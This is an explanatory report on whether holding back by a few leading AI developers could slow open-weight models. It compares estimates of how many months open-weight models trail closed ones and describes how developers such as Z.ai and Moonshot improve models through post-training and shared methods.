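# Whether restraint by a few leading developers can slow open-weight AI models

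## What are open-weight models, and what would it mean for leading developers to hold back?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the best-known AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are closed. They run on the developer's or its partners' computers, and users send requests and get answers without receiving the model. The best open-weight models trail these closed ones by a few months; the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. Many proposals for governing AI rely on the few leading companies choosing to hold something back. Whether that would slow open-weight models depends on what the companies hold back and what "slow" means.

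### Weights and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, split into short fragments called tokens, and computes a likely next token. The numbers inside the function are called weights, or parameters. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, measures how far the output is from the right one, slightly adjusts every weight to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

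Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of general data. Thinking Machines, a US company led by Mira Murati, pretrained its first model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). Post-training then shapes the model's reasoning, skills and behaviour. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well.

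A developer can produce a new flagship model through post-training alone. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro from its existing model K3 by using far more computing power for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding jobs. Moonshot AI's rival DeepSeek (2026) credited its V4.1-Flash model's gains to both new pretraining methods and a larger round of reinforcement learning.

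Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion for any one token, so the rule gives 6 × 41 billion parameters × 45 trillion tokens, or roughly 10²⁵ operations, which few organisations can pay for.

### Open weights, open source and closed models

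"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although news reports often use them interchangeably. In a Harvard lecture, the model builder Nathan Lambert explained that an open-weight release contains the trained weights, while an open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study how the developer made the model. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) counts Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as open source, and Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM as open-weight only. He treats openness as a spectrum. The chip maker Nvidia falls somewhere in the middle because it publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

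Fully open releases are rare among strong models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Without that information, an outsider can use and modify a model but cannot rebuild it.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people modify and resell the model freely. Other licences attach conditions. Kimi K3's requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model and earn above $20 million, and the licence of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert points out that courts have hardly tested these terms.

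Closed models vary too. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The customer gets much of the flexibility of an open model, but the provider can still monitor how the model is used and end the customer's access.

### Who releases strong open-weight models, and why

Chinese companies hold most of the top places among open-weight models. In its October 2026 ranking, which combines nine tests into one score, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points, against 58 for the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came next among open-weight models, with 32 each. Moonshot had not yet published the K3.1 Pro weights, but they were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, by early November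 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

Alibaba's position is less settled. It built much of its reputation on open Qwen models, but Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company withheld the weights of its newest flagship, unlike those of earlier ones. Less than three weeks later, it released a much smaller Qwen4 model for people to run on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

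In the United States, the newest entrant is Amazon, which released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat every open-weight model it tested on private tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses, with 65.4% on software engineering against 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Kimi scored higher on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the same table. Thinking Machines followed Inkling with Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's index. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra did poorly on Amazon's coding tests, and Nvidia matters more for how much it publishes than for how capable its models are. Meta and the French company Mistral also have current open-weight models.

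One reason developers give away such expensive models is to attract customers. Amazon says its customers want control, either to run a model on their own hardware or to adapt it to their own data. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed, and offers it as a base for customers to fine-tune on Tinker, the company's own platform. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) gives another reason, attributing Amazon's decision to release an open-weight model partly to the mediocre showing of its earlier closed models.

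Reputation also matters, and some licences make this explicit. Meta's has required products to display "Built with Llama", and Kimi K3's requires very large services to show the model's name. Lambert notes, though, that such clauses have mostly not stuck. Open release has won Chinese developers an audience. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

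Another motive is to sell more complements, which are products that people buy together. A company that sells chips or rents out computers gains when models are cheap, because cheap models increase demand for the machines that run them. Lambert lists this among the motives of large companies. It fits Nvidia and Amazon well but is a rather poor fit for Moonshot, whose main product is the model.

National policy is the remaining motive, and governments and campaigners state it more openly than companies do. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) includes his argument that the US needs to invest in open models because of competition from China. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. It is harder to say how far state policy explains what Moonshot or DeepSeek do, since a company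 can have both official approval and its own commercial reasons.

Most of these motives are commercial, so they can change with the market. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model without any agreement or law requiring it to.

### The companies that pretrain and the people who adapt

Writers often refer to "the open-weight community" as if it were one body. In fact the phrase covers two groups in very different positions.

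A few well-funded companies pretrain large models. Amazon compared Ergo with seven open-weight models from other developers. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the comparison left out, brings the number of serious contenders to about ten.

Other developers use the models these companies publish. In a developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and half used both open and closed ones. Many run a model unmodified, while others fine-tune it for a purpose. The team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence, for example, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. But fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining does, and many developers find even running a model a financial strain. The most common complaint in the survey, from 27% of respondents, was the cost of infrastructure and computing.

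The difference matters for any attempt at a slowdown. If the ten or so companies stopped publishing tomorrow, the adapters would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro and could go on specialising it for years, but it is hard to see which of them would pretrain its successor. The companies are also few and identifiable, unlike the adapters. The two groups do overlap a little. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, which pretrained Inkling from scratch, used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase.

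### Four kinds of restraint

"Holding back" can refer to at least four different decisions by a leading developer.

**Withholding weights** means keeping the model files private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already do this with their strongest models, though OpenAI and Google have published smaller open-weight ones. Open-weight models follow a few months behind even with this practice in place, so withholding weights would not be a new way to slow them.

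**Withholding methods** means not disclosing a model's design, its data, or the details of its training. A developer can release a model's weights but keep its methods secret, as Mozilla's finding on data recipes shows. DeepSeek published a technical report with V4.1-Flash, which gives competitors a lot of useful information.

**Delaying or limiting access** means finishing a model but releasing it later or only to some people. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security holes, to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences. Open-weight developers can do this too. Thinking Machines first offered Inkling 2 Small through its own platform and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testers had finished (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

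**Training more slowly** means doing fewer or smaller training runs than the developer could, or waiting between them. The 2026 proposals for "pacing" AI development are mainly about this.

Of these decisions, only slowing training affects what the leading developers can build. The others control who can use capabilities that already exist, so a company could take all of them and still make rapid progress in private. This report therefore distinguishes the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, from the public frontier, which excludes unreleased models.

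Each decision also deprives trailing developers of something different. Without the weights, they cannot copy the model directly, and without published methods, they must work out the techniques themselves. Limits on access deprive them of the model's answers, which they could use for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Slower training by the leaders gives them fewer new results to aim for.

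### What "slow" could mean

A slowdown of open-weight models could mean that they reach a given capability later, that they improve at a lower rate, or that they fall further behind the frontier. People tend to switch between these meanings without noticing, though the same change can be a slowdown in one sense and a speedup in another.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points. To illustrate, suppose that the frontier stands at 160 points and the best open-weight model at 152, and that both gain 2 points a month. The open-weight model is then four months behind and will reach 168 in eight months. The table shows where each would stand after those eight months at other speeds.

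| | Leaders' gain per month | Open-weight gain per month | Gap in points | Lag in months | Open-weight models reach 168 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 months |
| Leaders slow down, others carry on | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 months |
| Leaders slow down, others slow a little | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 10.7 months |
| Leaders speed up, others speed up a little | 3 | 2.5 | 12 | 4 | 6.4 months |

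If the leaders slow down and other developers don't, the leaders lose their whole lead, and a given dangerous capability appears in open-weight models on the same day it would have otherwise. If the other developers partly depend on the leaders, the capability appears almost three months later, but the gap in points between the two groups is half what it would have been. If everyone speeds up, the gap grows and the capability appears sooner.

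The lag in months is an equally unreliable guide, because it is four months in three of the cases even though the arrival dates differ by more than that. The date matters most to someone who worries about criminals getting a particular capability. Someone who wants defenders to have stronger models than attackers will care about the gap, and may even prefer that the leading developers not hold back.

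### Voluntary restraint and permanent release

*Beyond the Binary*, a report from February 2026, proposes that developers open their models in tiers, according to how much safety they have demonstrated. This is a sensible rule for a developer who wants one, but competitors can ignore it. The most capable open-weight model is the best one that anybody has published, so a single competitor can undo the others' restraint by publishing a model as capable as the ones they hold back.

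A release of weights also cannot be undone. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that a company that keeps the weights can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access, but can do none of this after releasing them. Users can also remove safety training by fine-tuning, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives no lasting protection. DeepSeek, for example, began phasing out its older V4-Pro model from its own service by announcing that it would send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash from 14 September 2026, but the copies of V4-Pro on other people's computers still work as before.

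Thinking Machines decided that it could release Inkling because the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for one company to apply, and the company expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier. But each strong release by any developer raises the baseline for the next, so a series of careful companies applying the same test can end up accepting much more risk than the first would have.

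The leading developers can therefore control their own models but not what others have already published. They can slow open-weight models only to the extent that the companies pretraining those models depend on the leading developers for methods, outputs to train on, or proof that something can be done.

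## How far behind are open-weight models?

In 2026, the best open-weight models have usually been two to six months behind the best public closed models on broad collections of well-known tests. On tests whose questions stay private, the lag is more often six to ten months. Each lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current level. Estimates differ because researchers choose different tests, models and start dates. They cannot include models that the leading developers have not released.

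### Counting the days

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) used the simplest method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used a score that Artificial Analysis provides for comparing models over time. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days from when a closed model with at least as high a score was first publicly available to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

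Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Any lag measured this way grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops at once. If nobody does so before 4 March 2027, the lag will have reached 184 days.

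The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and planned to publish the weights twelve days later (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Counting to the launch gives a lag of 52 days, which is the better figure for comparing what the companies can build. The date the weights came out is more relevant to concerns about uncontrolled use.

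Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days at its launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 by 95 days in July 2026 and Amazon's Ergo by 175 days in December. Ergo was the best American open-weight model but not the best in the world, so its lag shows how far behind Amazon was, not open-weight models in general.

A lag in days also leaves out how far the frontier has moved since. On 3 December the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. The lag would still have been 93 days if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 500.

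### Looking back and looking ahead

The lag is the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match. Most people who ask about the gap instead want to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one, which nobody can calculate yet.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, which matched o1-preview on several tests, 130 days later. In January 2025, the backward-looking lag was therefore 130 days. That was also the answer to the forward-looking question people had been asking in September, when nobody could know it. Likewise, the answer for Claude Fable 5.2 will be known only when somebody publishes an open-weight model that scores 368.

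Open-weight models that are three months behind will match today's closed models in three months only if they gain the same capabilities as fast as the closed models did. On Raschka's scale, the frontier passed 323 points on 9 June and 337 on 1 September, a rise of 14 points in 84 days. It then rose another 31 points in about three months. To match Fable 5.2 within three months, open-weight developers would have to repeat the second, much faster rise.

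Averages of past lags can also be misleading because they usually include only cases in which an open-weight model has caught up, so they leave out the slowest cases until one does.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most individual tests are useful for only a year or two, because models eventually answer nearly every question correctly and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Testers also do not always run old models on new tests. To address this, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows from the theory of school exams, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time.

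The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used a simple form of this theory to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

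The ECI applies the same idea to a model's overall score on each benchmark. The expected score is σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D, and α that bring the expected scores closest to all the scores it has collected. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because the benchmarks it shares with other models link it to the rest. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

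On this scale, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Individual scores are uncertain. Kimi K3, for example, scores 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7, which spans about four months of progress at the frontier.

### Epoch's estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in capability was 7 points. The lag varied widely over the period. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini, but DeepSeek-V2 came out about 14 months after GPT-4, the model it matched.

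The later figure of four months, or 8 points, dates from May 2026 and uses a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

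That rule is generous to open-weight models. When the researchers required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Roughly four months have therefore passed since the two sides' scores were last too close to tell apart, and six since they were last level. The six-month figure also fits better with the pace of closed models, which gain 14 points a year and so need almost seven months to gain 8.

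In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities alone. According to its *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cyber version of the index, scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This estimate covers a single field, so it does not mean that the overall lag had grown from four months to six or seven. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

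Epoch AI's published scores can also be used to calculate the lag for individual models. Each open-weight model in the table below had the highest score of any open-weight model when it came out. The last column shows how much earlier the first closed model with a higher score came out, without allowing for uncertainty. For Kimi K3, the table uses the date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights.

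| Open-weight model | Weights published | ECI | Best closed model at that date | Gap in points | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 147.5 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 6.9 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 153 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 210 |
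| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 144 |

Much of the movement in the gap and the lag comes from release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, and the gap jumped from 7.6 to 10.7 points while the lag grew by only three days. Kimi K3 cut the gap in half six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. A measurement in mid-June would have shown a lag of seven months, and one at the end of July would have shown less than five.

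The measured lag also depends on the index. DeepSeek-R1 was 34 days behind on the ECI and 130 on Raschka's scale, while Kimi K3 was 144 days behind on the ECI and 95 on his. Uncertainty in the scores could explain the disagreement over Kimi K3, since its lag is 95 days at the top of its ECI interval and 228 at the bottom.

Mozilla reached an estimate close to Epoch AI's using a different kind of measurement. The research organisation METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted separate trends to METR's results for open-weight and closed models and found that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months, so at any given date closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

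### Public and private tests

A developer can raise its model's score on a public test without making the model much better at anything else. It might leave the test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It might also try many training variations and keep whichever scores best, which researchers call hill-climbing. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and considers heavier hill-climbing by open-weight developers a plausible reason.

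A mid-2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions.

CAISI found an even bigger difference for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on a public test of repairing software, but they scored 44% and 60% on a private programming test that CAISI had built. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

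Tuning does not explain the whole difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch AI's four, because V4 Pro was not the best open-weight model at the time. On the ECI, too, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5 and about eight and a half months behind, but Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier with a higher score and a lag of five months. CAISI's eight months was DeepSeek's lag, and it became a figure for China as a whole because V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

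Private tests can also make the gap look too large. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the developer's own service and run open-weight models through other companies that promise not to store any data. If one of these companies sets a model up badly, the model scores lower than it should, and the fault can be hard to notice. To address this, CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented machines and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on one public test. Few other testers describe a similar check.

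Some "private" test questions are not entirely private either. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' services whenever someone tests their models. Such exposure could raise closed models' scores and make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

The private figures still seem closer to the truth for unfamiliar work, because CAISI found a long lag even after checking its setup. The same may be true outside tests. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer, but the test results are consistent with his view.

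### Kimi K3 and uneven skills

How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill, and Kimi K3 is the clearest example. When Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), so it had no lag in that skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with the estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag that had reassured American policymakers.

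A week later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems. The results CAISI (2026) reports were very different. One test contained 41 real security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious outcome was being able to run any code on the target machine. The strongest closed models achieved that outcome for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

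The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a model has to take over in 32 steps. An expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best two closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network has no defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

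The assessment shows a large gap but does not express it in months. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability on the Chrome test alone.

Results collected by Mozilla, most of them from the companies themselves, show the same unevenness in other fields. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 points behind Claude Fable 5 on a chess-style rating scale, which means Fable 5 should win about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was larger still in finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

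Even within cyber security, the lag depends on the task. In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of 4 to 7 months. AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short exercises.

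Researchers disagree on whether open-weight models lag further behind in cyber capabilities than overall. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be level overall with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, but level in cyber capabilities with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber than overall, but it used different tests and models. Its overall figure also relies on the more lenient of its rules for when a model has caught up. Under the stricter rule, the overall lag is six months, hardly shorter than the cyber lag.

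### Models that nobody outside can test

Every estimate so far measures how far open-weight models trail the best publicly available models. The leading developers use their models internally before releasing them and hold some back for longer. The true lag is therefore the measured lag plus the time a closed model of a given strength exists before outsiders can test it.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much this can add. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Alibaba published Qwen3-235B-Thinking that July, 100 days after o3's release and 217 days after its presentation. The 217-day figure is approximate because the version OpenAI presented may have differed from the one it released. It also excludes the time OpenAI had the model before presenting it.

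Restricted models cause a similar problem. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on enough public benchmarks, and its list of frontier models does not include Claude Mythos Preview. Yet AISI counted Mythos Preview's results among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for some time before October, so a comparison of what each company has internally would have to allow for the delay before release on both sides. But that delay counts in full when measuring how long the world has between a capability first appearing anywhere and the day anyone can download it.

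This makes the public lag a poor measure of whether restraint is working. If Anthropic had held Claude Fable 5.1 back until 1 October, the lag of K3.1 Pro on 4 November would have been at most 34 days instead of 64, unless another closed model had reached 337 first. Open-weight models would have seemed to be catching up, even though their developers had done nothing differently.

### Is the gap widening?

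The gap probably widened during 2025. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards on both the public and private tests. The ECI scores above also show a growing lag, from 34 days for R1 to 173 days for Kimi K2.5 a year later.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open-weight model had matched OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, eleven months after the first o1 model came out. DeepSeek-R1 also fell short, although it had scored level with o1-preview on other tests. The analysis rests on few models, and its conclusion is only that the gap was not shrinking.

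Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, but this is weaker evidence of a growing gap than it seems. The first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months, Epoch changed its method in between, and the uncertainty interval around the first figure easily includes the second.

There is also evidence that the gap has narrowed. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, while for closed models it doubles every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, and Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, so these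 trends are evidence of some narrowing but not a basis for a forecast.

AISI warned in its July report that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By December, an open-weight model had reached the early-summer frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither completed the hardest one. The lag between Mythos 5, from June 2026, and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

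These results suggest that the gap grew after DeepSeek-R1 and has fluctuated in 2026 without a clear trend. The recent narrowing on general tests is due in large part to one company, Moonshot, which made both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had not released the K3.1 Pro weights, the lag on Raschka's scale could have been as much as 177 days on 3 December, almost twice the actual lag.

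## How do open-weight developers and their users improve models so quickly?

Open-weight developers improve models quickly because they rarely start from scratch. A company pretrains one large base model, then spends most of a year training it further, using methods that its competitors have published. After each release, users make the model cheaper and faster to run. A study of 19 open-weight models suggests that about half of their recent progress came from sources other than better base models. But much of that half still requires a large company's computers.

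### One base model, five releases

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced five versions of GLM-5 in 2026.

| Model | Announced | Main change | Example of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11 February | New, larger base model | 42 to 50 on Artificial Analysis's index |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | Longer coding sessions | Keeps improving its work over hundreds of rounds |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Handles five times as much text at once | 62.0 to 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
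| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Post-training only | 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Runs some layers twice, accepts images | No scores published |

Only GLM-5 required a large new pretraining run. According to Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The table shows its gain over the previous version, GLM-4.7, on an older edition of the index, so the scores are not comparable with those in the October ranking.

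The next two releases were the same size as GLM-5. GLM-5.1 came out 55 days after GLM-5, according to SemiAnalysis. Z.ai's main claim was that GLM-5.1 kept running experiments and revising its approach on long tasks, where earlier models made quick gains and then got stuck. GLM-5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, up from 200,000. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose by 19 points, but its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, rose by less than four.

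GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a model improving without new pretraining. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the post-training, which took 59 days. The model's page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, reports that its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. Its ability to attack software grew faster than Z.ai had expected. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, its score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4.

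*Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Z.ai returned to the GLM-5 base and continued training it with a changed design, in which 28 of the layers run twice for each token. Running them twice gives the model more computation per token without adding parameters. Z.ai says this makes GLM-5.4 comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters, but its announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model, as Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. Z.ai has not yet published the weights, but plans to after what it calls safety hardening.

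These announcements came 71 days apart on average, a little slower than the leading developers' pace. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since coding agents became their main product.

Moonshot AI followed the same pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched 99 days after Kimi K3. The company reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

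### Why post-training moves fast

Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". An environment is a task together with the software in which a model can attempt it and a way to score the result. For example, it might be a copy of a real program with a known bug and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. For GLM-5, Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments from software engineering alone. A model can attempt each task any number of times, so a developer can keep adding environments and computing power for as long as the scores rise.

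*GLM-5.3*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives several other reasons. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months, so Z.ai can use the extra time to keep training. GLM-5.3 also works only with text and focuses on coding, which makes the final model easier to put together. Z.ai may be able to buy some of its training environments too, since American data companies have begun selling to Chinese developers. Lambert considers distillation from closed models a minor factor, though this is disputed.

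Of these reasons, quick release probably affects measured lags the most, but it doesn't make Z.ai's training any faster. It can avoid a long wait. As Cloutier and colleagues note, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

### How methods pass between developers

GLM-5 relies heavily on methods that its competitor DeepSeek invented and published. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts.

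When a language model produces a new token, it uses a step called attention to compare that token with all the earlier ones and draw information from the most relevant. The software stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer of the model so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. In a long text, these lists can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. With this method, the software stores a single short list per token and layer, and the model derives the keys and values from it.

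Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives the size of the short list as 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 for the common alternative that Z.ai tested. At two bytes per number and 78 layers, latent attention needs about 90,000 bytes per token, and the alternative needs about 320,000. A text of 200,000 tokens therefore takes 18 gigabytes instead of 64.

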